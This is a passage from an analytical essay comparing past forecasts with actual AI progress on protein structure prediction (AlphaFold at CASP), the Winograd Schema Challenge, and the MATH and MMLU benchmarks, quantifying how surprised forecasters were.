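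DeepMind first entered in 2018, with a program called AlphaFold. For each pair of amino acids, it estimated the probability of each possible distance between them, whereas most earlier programs had predicted only whether the two touched. It then adjusted the chain to fit these distances as closely as possible. On the hardest targets it averaged 58 points, about six more than the next team, according to a Fortune article quoted in *In a major scientific breakthrough, A.I. predicts the exact shape of proteins*. The best score two years earlier had been around 40.

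DeepMind redesigned the program for the 2020 contest. AlphaFold 2 predicted the positions of the atoms directly, and its designers trained all its parts together to make the final structure accurate. Its median score was 92.4 over all targets and 87 on the hardest, where it was about 26 points ahead of its nearest competitor. About two thirds of its predictions scored above 90.

### AlQuraishi's forecast of December 2018

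The best forecast on record comes from Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had entered his own program in the 2018 contest. In a blog post published a few days after the conference, *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2018), he wrote that protein structure prediction was not yet solved. But if the trend continued, including AlphaFold's jump, then "perhaps in two CASPs, i.e. four years" it could be called solved "in terms of gross topology", meaning the overall fold. He put this at a mean GDT_TS of 85 "or so".

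He added several qualifications. He wrote that "we have no real reason to believe" the trend would continue, at least without new conceptual breakthroughs. He called a solution "conceivable within ~5 years" but saw compelling reasons to argue either way. He also thought that people might have left the conference "a bit too optimistic", because a laboratory like DeepMind enters a field only once.

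His forecast of 85 was for the hardest targets, on which AlphaFold 2 scored 87. (The 87 is a median and his forecast was a mean, but they are close enough to compare here.) The field reached the level he forecast in two years instead of four. If four years was his median and the chance was the same each year, he gave this a 29% probability, for 1.8 bits of surprise. His caveats suggest a later median. If "conceivable within ~5 years" meant a 30% chance, the probability within two years was 13%, or 2.9 bits, which is still a mild surprise.

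AlQuraishi himself was far more surprised than that. In AlQuraishi (2020), *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, he wrote, "Never in my life had I expected to see a scientific advance so rapid." Some people on Twitter had quoted his old post as a correct prediction, but he replied that he "most certainly had not" predicted this. He restated his 2018 forecast as a median score between 70 and 90 at CASP15, the 2022 contest. He added that he had also expected, but never written down, that scores above 90 for most targets would take another ten years, until the late 2020s.

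The second forecast was wrong by a wider margin. If ten years was its median, it implied a 13% probability of success within two years, the same as Rémi Coulom's remark about Go. But "not until the late 2020s" sounds more confident than a median estimate, so the implied probability may have been lower.

It is also only a recollection. If hindsight bias distorted it, his real expectation in 2018 was even later. But a person who has just been astonished may also exaggerate how little they expected the result. His 2018 post offers some support for his memory. By a stricter version of the score, he found the field "much further down from a 'solution'". For designing drugs, which requires an accuracy of about 1 ångström around the binding site, he couldn't tell whether the field had made any progress. He didn't say when he expected the field to meet either standard.

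AlQuraishi also reported learning before the 2020 conference that DeepMind would declare the problem solved. He assumed this meant a median of around 80, so even a specialist with advance notice guessed 12 points too low.

### What others had written before November 2020

Apart from AlQuraishi's post, hardly anyone seems to have published a forecast with a date. *14th Community Wide Experiment* (2020) set out CASP's plans for the 2020 contest. The organisers hoped to learn more about how well deep learning worked for complexes, which are several proteins bound together, and gave no sign of expecting a solution for single proteins that year.

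In 2008 CASP added a separate category for refining rough predictions. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, the reasoning was that programs that learn from data could improve predictions only up to a point, and that atomic accuracy would require simulating the physical forces. AlphaFold 2 reached that accuracy without such a simulation, and CASP's organisers concluded that the assumption was probably wrong. AlQuraishi thought that he too might have called this accuracy impossible without physics. People who thought a simulation was necessary had a reason to expect a long wait, but they don't seem to have written down how long.

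Forecasting platforms add little evidence of what people expected. A Metaculus question on whether there will be a breakthrough in predicting protein structure before 2031 stands at 99%, but that estimate mostly reflects what AlphaFold 2 has already achieved.

The reactions afterwards are much easier to find. Moult declared in late 2020 that "in some sense, the problem is solved", according to Nature's *After AlphaFold* (2022). The organisers used the word "astonishingly" to describe the new scores in their own overview, and Lupas and colleagues wrote that no one was prepared for the scores. All of them already knew the outcome, and none said what probability they would have given it in 2018.

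The assessors' reaction is better evidence than the rest, because they acted on it before they knew whose predictions they were judging. In August 2020 they met online to discuss an anonymous team, group 427. One assessor, Nick Grishin, said that either the group was close to solving the folding problem "or they cheated somehow". Andrei Lupas's department then supplied a test that nobody could cheat on. It had held X-ray data on a microbe's membrane protein for almost a decade but couldn't work out the structure. Using group 427's prediction, it did so in half an hour, Lupas told Chemistry World (2020). If experienced assessors took cheating seriously as an explanation, they presumably thought an honest result this good was very unlikely in 2020, though this doesn't show that they had expected to wait decades for one.

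### How far above the trend was the 2020 result?

Because there are so few written forecasts, a better test is what someone would have predicted for 2020 by extending the earlier scores on the hardest targets.

AlQuraishi's 2018 analysis lets us estimate the rate of progress before DeepMind arrived. He calculated that AlphaFold's gain was about 1.8 times the average gain per contest between 2012 and 2016. The best score had risen 18 points, from about 40 to 58, so the earlier average was about 10 points per contest. These figures are rounded and come from slightly different measures, and AlQuraishi advised taking his trend with "a mountainful of salt", so the results below could be off by several points.

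| Assumption | Prediction for 2020 | AlphaFold 2's 87 was higher by |
|---|---|---|
| No progress after 2016, as in the decade before 2012 | 40 | 47 points |
| Average gain of 2012–2016 (10 per contest) | 60 | 27 points |
| Average gain of 2012–2018 (12.7 per contest) | 71 | 16 points |
| Same gain as in 2018 (18 points) | 76 | 11 points |

The third line gives 83 for 2022, close to the 85 that AlQuraishi expected for that year, so the reconstruction seems about right.

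Including the 2018 result removes a good part of the surprise, but not all of it. Even someone who expected DeepMind to repeat its full 2018 gain would have predicted a 2020 score 11 points too low. Scores also usually become harder to raise as they approach the maximum. Measuring the distance from 100 allows for this. That distance fell 30%, from 60 in 2016 to 42 in 2018. Another 30% cut would have brought the score to 71 in 2020, the same as the third line of the table, but AlphaFold 2 cut the distance by 69%.

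AlQuraishi also mentioned that the gain from 2014 to 2016 was about as large as AlphaFold's, so the three gains up to 2018 were roughly 2, 18 and 18 points. Three gains are a weak basis for predicting a fourth. Treating them as a random sample, and using Student's t distribution to allow for its small size, gives a probability of about 13%, or 2.9 bits, that the next gain would be 29 points or more. Adding five contests with no gain, for the flat years from 2002 to 2012, lowers the probability to about 1.4%, or 6 bits. The answer depends mostly on whether a forecaster in 2018 thought the stagnation was over for good. The rise in contact accuracy from 20% to 70% in four years was a good reason to think so.

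The other teams made almost exactly the progress expected from the trend in the contests up to 2016. AlphaFold 2's nearest competitor was about 26 points behind it on the hardest targets, which puts the competitor's score at about 61. Extending the trend gives 60. In 2018 the second-best team had also improved by almost exactly the expected amount. A forecast based on the academic groups would have been right about them but would have missed the progress of a single company, as in Go.

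In 2018, AlQuraishi wrongly suspected that DeepMind's engineering had produced a one-time gain. He thought the trend would continue only with new conceptual breakthroughs, which the same team made within two years.

### What "solved" covered, and the contests since

Some scientists objected that the announcement claimed too much. Within days, the crystallographer Helliwell pointed out in *DeepMind and CASP14* that a protein's function depends on the exact positions of its atoms, which researchers have to check case by case. A third of all proteins contain metals, and predicting which metal binds where was still an unsolved problem, as was predicting the binding of most other small molecules. Proteins also move as they work, but AlphaFold 2 predicted a single static shape.

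Another objection is that AlphaFold 2 doesn't model how the chain gets from its unfolded state to its final shape, which is what many biologists mean by the "protein folding problem". It also relies on the sequences of related proteins, whereas a real protein folds without them. Kryshtafovych and colleagues answered that accuracy in 2020 no longer dropped for targets with few known relatives. AlQuraishi conceded the point about the folding process, which he said might take 5, 10 or 100 years to explain.

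The organisers' claim was narrower than many headlines. In CASP's press release, *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could 'revolutionise' medical research* (2020), one organiser called the problem "largely solved for single proteins" and named complexes as the next task. AlQuraishi's forecasts were also about single proteins, so AlphaFold 2 was just as early by his standard despite these objections. The objections do weaken the claim about "decades". A biologist who expected to wait decades may have been thinking of the whole folding process, and in that case AlphaFold 2 did not prove them wrong. It also did not disprove AlQuraishi's 2018 estimate that the field could be "20 years out" from predicting the shape of an individual protein, such as a mutated or artificial one, without using information from related proteins.

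After the 2020 contest he predicted that complexes would be easier than single proteins had been, and this looks right so far. The success rate for the overall structure of complexes was 90% in 2022, up from 31% in 2020, according to Proteopedia's *Theoretical models*. Most of the improvement came from teams that had built a version of AlphaFold 2 into their own programs. Some predictions still failed badly, and the best one for one large protein scored only 24.

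Forecasters had meanwhile become too confident in DeepMind. Metaculus' *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021) asked about the 2022 contest. Users gave DeepMind or another Alphabet company a 90% chance of winning, but none did. That is 3.3 bits of surprise, more than for AlphaFold 2 under AlQuraishi's four-year forecast. One essayist on Metaculus had put the chance at only 40%, mainly because DeepMind might not enter.

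By the 2024 contest, predicting the overall fold of single proteins was no longer much of a test. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues found in *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* that the teams had missed no folds. The remaining errors were in irregular regions, truncated sequences and proteins that change shape when they bind to others. For complexes, the organisers saw "enormous progress", but in CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment* they judged the accuracy still lower than for single proteins. They also planned to expand the tests on proteins that switch between several shapes.

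That contest ended in Rome in November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and complexes. The team's program runs several prediction engines side by side and picks the best of their structures. Mao and Yang give rankings but no scores, so it is unclear how much of the gap between complexes and single proteins remains.

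## Commonsense reasoning: the Winograd Schema Challenge

CASP directly tests what biologists wanted programs to do, which is predict the shapes of proteins. The Winograd Schema Challenge was meant to test common sense indirectly, by having programs work out what pronouns refer to in made-up sentences. Nobody needed this ability for its own sake, but the researchers who promoted the test in the 2010s thought a program had to have a good deal of common sense to pass. Programs trained on text reached the pass mark in 2019, and the same researchers then concluded that the test hadn't measured common sense.

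### The test and the claims made for it

The computer scientist Terry Winograd gave the original example in his 1972 thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen. When "advocated" replaces "feared", readers take it to mean the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so readers must be using what they know about councils, protests and violence.

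In 2011 Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto proposed using such pairs of sentences, which he called Winograd schemas, as a replacement for the Turing test. In a Turing test, a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, and chatbots had fooled judges with jokes and evasions. In Levesque's test, the program sees one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and picks one of two answers.

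The random choice sets the score for guessing at 50%. A program that always picks the noun closest to the pronoun will give the same answer for both sentences in a pair, so it will be right about one and wrong about the other. The same is true of any rule that ignores the word that changes.

A rule that looked only at the changed word might still do better than chance, and Levesque tried to exclude sentences that allowed this. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" does not qualify, because pills can't be pregnant. Nor does a sentence about a racecar that passed a school bus because it was going so fast, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

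In their 2012 paper *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern called the test "Google-proof" and wrote that a large collection of English text "would likely not help much". They found it "wildly implausible" that the statistics of words like "feared" and "advocated" would tell a program whether "they" refers to the councilmen or the demonstrators. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz describe the task as "far beyond the current state of the art" on a web page with the same title.

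### How scores rose from 58% to 90%

The contest was held only once, on 11 July 2016, and the software company Nuance offered a $25,000 prize. Good schemas were hard to write, so the organisers used 60 pronoun questions from existing texts, such as children's books, for the first round. A program had to score at least 90% to go on to the real schemas.

The best of the six programs got 58%, or 35 of the 60 questions. Someone who tossed a coin for 60 two-way questions would do at least that well 12% of the time, and the best of six coin-tossers would do so about half the time. Some questions could have more than two possible answers, so 58% may be slightly better than it looks. Quartz reported the next month that computers "still have less common sense than a toddler" and noted that Google, Baidu and the other leading companies in language processing had not entered.

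Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, collected the scores that followed. Three of the five authors had helped develop the test, and the other two had worked on beating it. Most of the scores are for a set of 273 published sentences known as WSC273:

| Date | Questions | Score | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | 60 contest questions | 58% | neural network with added knowledge |
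| 2018 | WSC273 | 57.1% | hand-written rules and searches for relevant facts |
| June 2018 | WSC273 | 63.7% | language model built for the task |
| February 2019 | WSC273 | 70.7% | GPT-2, not fine-tuned |
| May 2019 | WSC273 | 72.5% | BERT, fine-tuned |
| June 2019 | WNLI | 89.0% | RoBERTa, fine-tuned |
| November 2019 | WSC273 | 90.1% | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande |
| 2020 | WSC273 | 88.3% | GPT-3, not fine-tuned |

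The main change was the arrival of large pretrained language models. A language model learns to predict words from the words around them, and a pretrained one has done this on a huge amount of general text before anyone adapts it to a task. One can then replace the pronoun in a schema with each of the two candidates and check which version the model assigns a higher probability.

The other change was fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples similar to the test. BERT, a Google model from 2018, scored 60.3% without it. Vid Kocijan and his co-authors achieved the May 2019 result by fine-tuning BERT on pronoun questions that they had partly generated from Wikipedia (*A Surprisingly Robust Trick for Winograd Schema Challenge*, 2019). Another group achieved the November result by fine-tuning RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on a much larger collection called WinoGrande.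 Fine-tuning was not essential, though, since GPT-3, a far larger model, came within two points of the November result without it.

WNLI turns schemas into true-or-false questions. A program reads the sentence about the councilmen and has to judge whether "The demonstrators feared violence" follows from it. In 2018, systems based on BERT did no better on WNLI than they would have by always giving the more common answer. Kocijan's group got 74.7% by turning the questions back into pronoun questions and fine-tuning on those. The 89.0% is the more convincing result in one respect, because WNLI's test questions came from schemas that nobody had published, so a model could not have come across them on the web. (Kocijan and colleagues date it to June 2019, but the paper they cite for it is from July.)

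Well before these results, Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz had set the contest's pass mark in *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*. It was 90% or three percentage points below the level of human agreement, whichever was higher. People had scored 92% on about half of the published sentences, which put the mark at 90%, so 90.1% was just enough to pass. On WNLI people scored 96%, which would have put the mark at 93%, so 89.0% would have failed.

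Progress was also faster than the recent trend. Between June 2018 and May 2019, the best score on WSC273 rose by 8.8 points, or 0.8 a month. At that rate, it would have been about 77% in November 2019 and would have reached 90% in early 2021. It actually reached 90% in November 2019, some sixteen months earlier, after the number of wrong answers fell from 75 to 27 in six months.

### What people had predicted

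The test's designers don't seem to have predicted when a program would pass it. Before the contest, Morgenstern and her co-authors thought there might be no entrants, and planned to repeat it every year or two. They evidently expected to wait, but the phrase "far beyond the current state of the art" describes the programs of the time and gives no number of years.

The 2012 paper did make a prediction about method. Kocijan and colleagues concede that large language models do very well at these questions "in contrast to our expectations and predictions". The size of the surprise depends on which sentence of the 2012 paper one uses. If "would likely not help much" left a 25% chance that text would help a lot, the surprise was 2 bits. If "wildly implausible" meant a 1% chance, it was 6.6 bits. But that phrase was about a single example, and the prediction was probably about word counts and search-engine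 results, an idea of frequency that Kocijan and colleagues now call much too simple.

Other researchers had doubted the test from the start. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, warned Davis by email that it would encourage "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved the puzzle without any understanding. Two months later Ed Hovy, a specialist in language processing, told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably work out how to do it, and eight years later one more or less did. Neither man said when he expected the test to be solved. Their warnings are impressive, but they come from a retrospective by the test's designers, who had good reason to include the ones that came true.

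*On the Winograd Schema*, a sceptical paper from October 2018, discusses a sentence about Dave, who wants to be a guitarist because "it is a great instrument". The paper argues that data-driven methods would almost certainly get "it" wrong without background knowledge, because the word "guitar" never appears. But both candidates for the pronoun have to be in the text of a Winograd schema, so this sentence isn't one, and the 2019 scores don't show whether the forecast was right or wrong.

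The Metaculus question *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (Anthony, 2018) opened on 16 June 2018, when the best published score was about 64%. The combined forecast of its 77 participants ended at 88.7, but forecasting stayed open until May 2020, six months after the 90.1% result. The final figure therefore mostly reflects scores that people could already look up, and it doesn't show what they expected in June 2018.

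The question resolved as ambiguous at the end of 2020, probably because no contest took place. Commonsense Reasoning, the group that promoted the challenge, had announced by 2019 that Nuance no longer sponsored it and that the prize was no longer offered. So a forecast of 88.7 can't count as a success or a failure, even though programs had reached about that score outside the contest.

### The two-year forecast in Yudkowsky's essay

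The best-known forecast about Winograd schemas appears in Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (October 2017). Yudkowsky describes a conference panel at which well-known AI researchers agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one panellist named a robot that puts away dishes without breaking them. Another named Winograd schemas, where a recent result was in the 50–60% range, and said that "in the next two years, we will not get 80, 90% on that".

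Yudkowsky writes that there was an unexpected breakthrough a few months later. Results hadn't reached 80%, but he thought the panellist might be getting nervous "with one year left to go". He cites a paper that reached 70% as an example of the progress.

This was probably less of a breakthrough than it seemed. The only 70% score that Kocijan and colleagues list for 2017 was on a modified version of the test, and such versions are usually hand-picked subsets of the questions. A system by the same lead author as the 70% one scored 52.8% on all of WSC273 that year, which is close to what guessing would score.

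Yudkowsky doesn't date the panel. The recent result was presumably the 58% from July 2016, and the panel must have met at least a few months before October 2017, so the two years ended between the second half of 2018 and the middle of 2019. During that time the best score on WSC273 rose from 64% to 72.5%. The first score above 80% on any version was the 89.0% on WNLI in June or July 2019. The forecast therefore held unless the panel met in the summer of 2017, which would be hard to reconcile with "one year left to go".

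The panel's two-year forecast only just held. Suppose the panel met around the start of 2017, and "very confident" meant 90%. If the chance was constant over time, a 10% chance within two years becomes 12% within two and a half, so the WNLI result was a surprise of 3 bits. If "very confident" meant 95%, it was 4 bits. The panel may therefore have been right about the two years and still have expected a much longer wait than the one that followed.

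Yudkowsky complained that researchers who were sure about the distant future had so little to say about the next two years. He didn't claim that the panellist had been wrong, and he praised the wide margin of error. The anecdote supports his complaint, as far as one can rely on one participant's account, but it isn't evidence that an expert's forecast failed.

### Did the programs need common sense to pass?

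Levesque and colleagues claimed that a program needs background knowledge to do better than guessing, and that a large collection of text would not be much help. Programs that learned from text alone later scored 90%. At least one of the claims must be wrong, and people still disagree about which.

Kocijan and colleagues mostly give up the claim about knowledge. They now think it was a mistake to assume that a computer must solve these questions the way a person does. One could instead give up the claim about text and conclude that the models learned some of the relevant facts about councils, suitcases and sacks of potatoes in training.

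Obvious word associations, the simplest explanation that doesn't involve commonsense knowledge, can't account for much of the 90.1% score. In one sentence, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A program could choose the roof because people often talk about repairing roofs and seldom about repairing trees. Researchers found 37 such sentences among the 273. A program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57%. To reach 90.1%, a program had to get at least 209 of the other 236 right, or 89%.

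A 2021 experiment by Yanai Elazar and others provides better evidence. They tightened the scoring and corrected for clues in the sentences and for what the models had learned from training on similar questions. Scores dropped significantly. However, the experiment covered only fine-tuned systems, so it doesn't explain how GPT-3 got 88.3%. In other research, models that had chosen the right noun often failed to pick the right explanation for their answer, a mistake that a person who knows why a trophy won't fit into a suitcase would rarely make.

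The test also covered very little of common sense. Davis wrote most of the schemas, at about three an hour. According to Kocijan and colleagues, only one requires reasoning about what one person knows about another's beliefs, and hardly any involve practical work such as knitting or farming. Even a score of 100% achieved through commonsense reasoning would have shown little about those areas.

The result was surprising in two ways. Systems reached the score sooner than the trend suggested, which is a reason to expect faster progress. But they could do much less than the test's designers had expected of a system with that score, so we should also expect less when the next test is passed. Someone who counts only the early score will overestimate how much the forecasters underestimated progress.

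### The harder test, and whether it moved the goal

*WinoGrande* (2019) tried to repair the test. Paid crowd workers wrote about 44,000 similar sentences. *WinoGrande* then trained many simple classifiers on RoBERTa's numerical summaries of the sentences and removed the sentences that more than three quarters of the classifiers got right, leaving 12,282. The paper thanks Morgenstern, Davis and Gary Marcus, three of the people behind the original challenge, for their feedback. People scored 94% on the new test, and the best program at first scored 79.1%.

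The gap narrowed quickly, and by 2021 a model fine-tuned on WinoGrande and other tests of common sense had scored 91.3%, within three points of the human score. Kocijan and colleagues thought this reflected little progress in common sense, and they found many of the WinoGrande sentences badly made. One mentions "square tablecloths" just before the reader has to decide whether the tables or the tablecloths were square. More than half of the sentences left after filtering had also lost their twins, so a rule that ignores the key word could score above 50% on them.

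WinoGrande scores also seem to have partly reflected how well a model had adapted to the benchmark. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 87.5% after seeing a few examples, according to *WinoWhat* (2025). The specialised model of 2021 scored higher, although GPT-4 was much more capable in general.

The designers may seem to have moved the goal once a program had reached it. Levesque and his co-authors had wanted a test where, if people passed it, "we would say they were thinking". Kocijan and colleagues asked for something else only after a program had reached the written pass mark. Their suggestions included free-form answers about a long document and carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Davis and Marcus were also well-known critics of language models, so a conclusion that the models still lacked common sense suited them.

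This is a fair criticism of the test as a forecast of what would impress its designers, but a weaker criticism of their conclusion. Nobody could check whether a high score goes together with wider common sense until some program had a high score. The programs that achieved one still made elementary mistakes elsewhere. Hofstadter had predicted this outcome eight years in advance, so the objection was not invented afterwards.

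Yudkowsky explained why this should keep happening in an essay written two years before programs passed the test. People are unsure how much thinking each task requires, so the impressive-sounding tasks that AI manages first will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. When a program passes a test early, people should therefore raise their opinion of AI somewhat, but also conclude that the task was easier than it looked. Yudkowsky thought Deep Blue's victory had mainly shown that chess was easier than it looked.

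The same argument doesn't justify dismissing every new result. Kocijan and colleagues based their judgement on systems from around 2019 to 2022, so it can't show what later systems can do. Chatbots now answer open questions about long documents and follow new instructions every day. The remaining doubt is more about how reliably they do easy tasks.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, which would comfortably have met the pass mark of the 2016 contest. People answered one question from each group, without calculators or other tools, and got 90.8% right.

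Kelly and colleagues then counted a group as correct only if a model answered each of its four variants correctly all four times. The average for the top five models fell to 85.8%, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 92.4%. If Astra's errors had been spread at random, it would have gotten all 16 answers right in only about 70% of groups (0.978^16). It did better because it got roughly a dozen questions wrong nearly every time and almost always got the others right. Nobody measured how consistent people are.

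Only 16 of the questions are about common sense and the physical world, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. In another 8%, the model answered a familiar riddle without noticing that a detail had changed, or accepted a false premise. Levesque's paired sentences were meant to expose the first of these mistakes, missing a changed detail. But the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed in mid-2026, so the exam exaggerates how often models fail at easy questions. They also expect to keep changing the exam. They call the reliability that people take for granted "a moving target", which they think will eventually include difficult mathematics.

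## The MATH benchmark and other written tests, 2021 to 2025

There is a much better record of what people expected for MATH, a test of competition mathematics, than for the Winograd Schema Challenge. In August 2021, five months after the test came out, Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, one of its creators, had his research group pay forecasters to predict the best score any program would reach by 30 June of each of the next four years. The forecasters gave full probability distributions, which are more precise than a phrase like "about ten years".

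### What the tests ask

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presented 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. In one of them, a boy has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the task is to find how many different pairs he can pick. The answer is 7, because he can pick two yellow marbles or any of six pairs of different colours. All the problems have short answers like this, and a computer checks only whether the program's final answer matches the correct one, not how the program reached it.

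The problems are hard for most people too. Six university students each tried 20 of them, with an hour to work and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 8 right. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 right and made arithmetic errors on the other two. The best language model, a version of GPT-2, scored 6.9%. GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger, did slightly worse.

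MMLU is a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, with questions from school level to professional exams. Mai and Liang (2024) found in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that model developers often measure MMLU scores inconsistently, so a small gap between a forecast and a reported score may mean little. QuALITY asks multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long.

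### The forecasts of August 2021

Steinhardt's group used Hypermind, a platform where people earn money for accurate forecasts. Between 60 and 70 people predicted scores on MATH, MMLU and two tests of computer vision. Something Something v2 tests whether a program can recognise what is happening in a short video. The robust version of CIFAR-10 measures how often a program still recognises a small picture after someone has altered it slightly to fool the program.

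These were the forecasts for June 2022 and the actual best scores:

| Test | Combined forecast | Best score | Position in the forecast distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | above the 90% interval |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | above the 90% interval |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | high, but inside the interval |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 70.4% | 66.6% | low, but inside the interval |

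The forecasters expected the record score on MATH to rise by about 6 percentage points, and it rose by 43. They expected the MMLU record, which started at 49.8%, to rise by about 7 points, and it rose by 18.

A 90% interval normally leaves out 5% at each end, so the forecasters gave less than a 5% chance to a MATH score as high as the real one, and the same is true for MMLU. Each result was a surprise of more than 4.3 bits. The surprise for MATH was probably much larger, since many of the forecasters considered a score of even 20% extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

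The MATH forecasts also allow a check on the formula that turns a stated wait into a probability. The forecasters' median for June 2025 was 52%, so they expected a score of about 50% to take nearly four years. It took ten and a half months. From those two times alone, the formula gives a 15% chance of success that soon, or 2.8 bits of surprise, but the forecasters had put the chance below 5%. The formula underestimates the surprise here because the forecasters expected scores to climb gradually. The 2.9 bits for Rémi Coulom's remark about Go may be too low for the same reason.

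CIFAR-10 was the only one of the four tests that measured something like safety, and the only one on which programs did worse than forecast. Steinhardt found this worrying and took it as a sign that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety slowly. But the shortfall was under 4 points and inside the 90% interval, so by itself it is weak evidence for his conclusion.

### Were the Hypermind forecasters unusually bad?

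There are some reasons to think so. The prize money was only about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's website also limited the width of the distributions people could enter, which made some intervals too narrow. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that his MMLU interval would have included the result if he had been free to widen it. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

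Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record and a particular interest in AI, for a forecast of the best MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety could enter any probability distribution. It gave only about a 25% chance to a score above 50.3%, the score a program then reached in 2022.

Steinhardt had expected even less. In August 2021 he wrote that the Hypermind forecast of 52% by 2025 "still just seems wild to me", and that he wasn't sure the top of his own range would have included 50%. A year later he concluded that the forecasters had done better than he had, and suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse than he had. He had no numbers from other researchers. His evidence was that he usually expected faster progress than his colleagues did, and that someone had called MATH a pointless test because it was so far beyond what models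 could do.

Alexander Wei, one of Steinhardt's doctoral students, says that in 2021 Steinhardt had him forecast how good AI would be at mathematics by July 2025. Wei says he predicted 30% on MATH and thought everyone else was too optimistic. The best score passed 30% three years before that date. However, Wei told this story in July 2025, while announcing that an OpenAI model had performed at gold-medal level on that year's Olympiad problems, and the low forecast made a good contrast. His account agrees with what Steinhardt wrote in 2021, but it is the only source for the forecast.

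The best score on MATH by the end of 2024 was 94.8%, according to the Metaculus question by Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*. Hypermind's interval for June 2025 had been roughly 40% to 60%. The combined forecast on Barnett's question finished at 95%, but as on the Winograd question, people could keep updating it long after the early results were known.

The size of the 2022 surprise depended on when Google released Minerva, a language model with extra training in mathematics. Minerva scored 50.3%, when the previous record was about 7%, and Google happened to release it on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts resolved. If Google had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, and Steinhardt would have reported slower progress on MATH than expected. The forecasters' 2023 prediction of 21% would then have been off by even more.

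### The forecasts for June 2023

After the miss, Steinhardt encouraged researchers to write down their own forecasts. He published his in July 2022 in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, basing them on an hour's discussion with his research group. A year later, in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he compared his forecasts for MATH and MMLU with the results, neither of which was surprising. The best MATH score was 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast (41st percentile), and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, somewhat above his median (66th percentile).

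The Metaculus crowd made similar forecasts at the same time, a little higher than Steinhardt's, and did slightly better overall. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* stated that the 2022 result had been well outside Hypermind's intervals, which may have helped the forecasters.

Hypermind is the only group with forecasts on record for both years, so it is the best test of whether forecasters had learned from their error. They had learned on MATH, where their distribution was narrower than Steinhardt's and still contained the result. But they underestimated progress on MMLU again, and the result was far above their range. In July 2022 their median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, a gain of only 5 points, although the record had just risen by 18. If they had assumed another 18-point gain, they would have forecast 85%, close to the actual 86.4%.

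Steinhardt had publicly called the 72.5% too low. He calculated that a model combining the strengths of two existing ones, Minerva and DeepMind's Chinchilla, would already score 74.2%. The Hypermind forecasters had another month to revise their numbers after he published this. Some of the forecasts may have been old ones that nobody had updated.

For MATH, though, a forecast that repeated the previous year's gain would have been 94%, which is 24 points too high.

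Steinhardt also checked whether his reasons had been right. He had listed several possible improvements to Minerva, each worth a few points on MATH, and thought a total gain of 14 points was easy to imagine. The actual gain was about 18 points, reported in an OpenAI paper that used a fine-tuned GPT-4. By his estimate, about 11 points came from a larger and better-trained model, and 8 from training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions. He subtracted a point because OpenAI had used less mathematical text than Google. He had thought of most of these factors, but he forgot that new models also train on more data and that a new system can be worse than the old one in some ways. He graded his reasoning on MATH "good but not great".

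The 69.6% also depended on the rules. The same OpenAI paper reported a score about 10 points higher with a better method of choosing among many attempts, but Steinhardt excluded it because the training had used data that the rules didn't allow. In August 2023 another group reported 84.3% by letting GPT-4 write and run code. One of the test's makers objected that code makes many competition problems far easier, because a program can try a thousand possible answers. Someone else replied that people also want to know how well AI can use tools.

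In 2022, one person predicted that AI would reach expert level on MATH during 2023. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) gives that prediction a B+, comparing the higher figure of 84.3%, which allowed the use of code, with the medallist's 90%. Without code, the forecast would have been about 20 points too high. So by 2022 at least one person expected faster progress on MATH than occurred.

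Later summaries don't always describe this round correctly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* mentions the 41st percentile in a paragraph saying that forecasters "again underestimated progress", but a result at the 41st percentile is below the median, so Steinhardt had overestimated progress on MATH. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year. That may be true, but it can't be measured, because the only evidence of their earlier views is Steinhardt's general remarks and what he called "informal hallway conversations". Steinhardt thought part of the apparent improvement came from asking people for numbers and offering them a little money for being right, and part came from relying on volunteers, who may be better at forecasting than other researchers.

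### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

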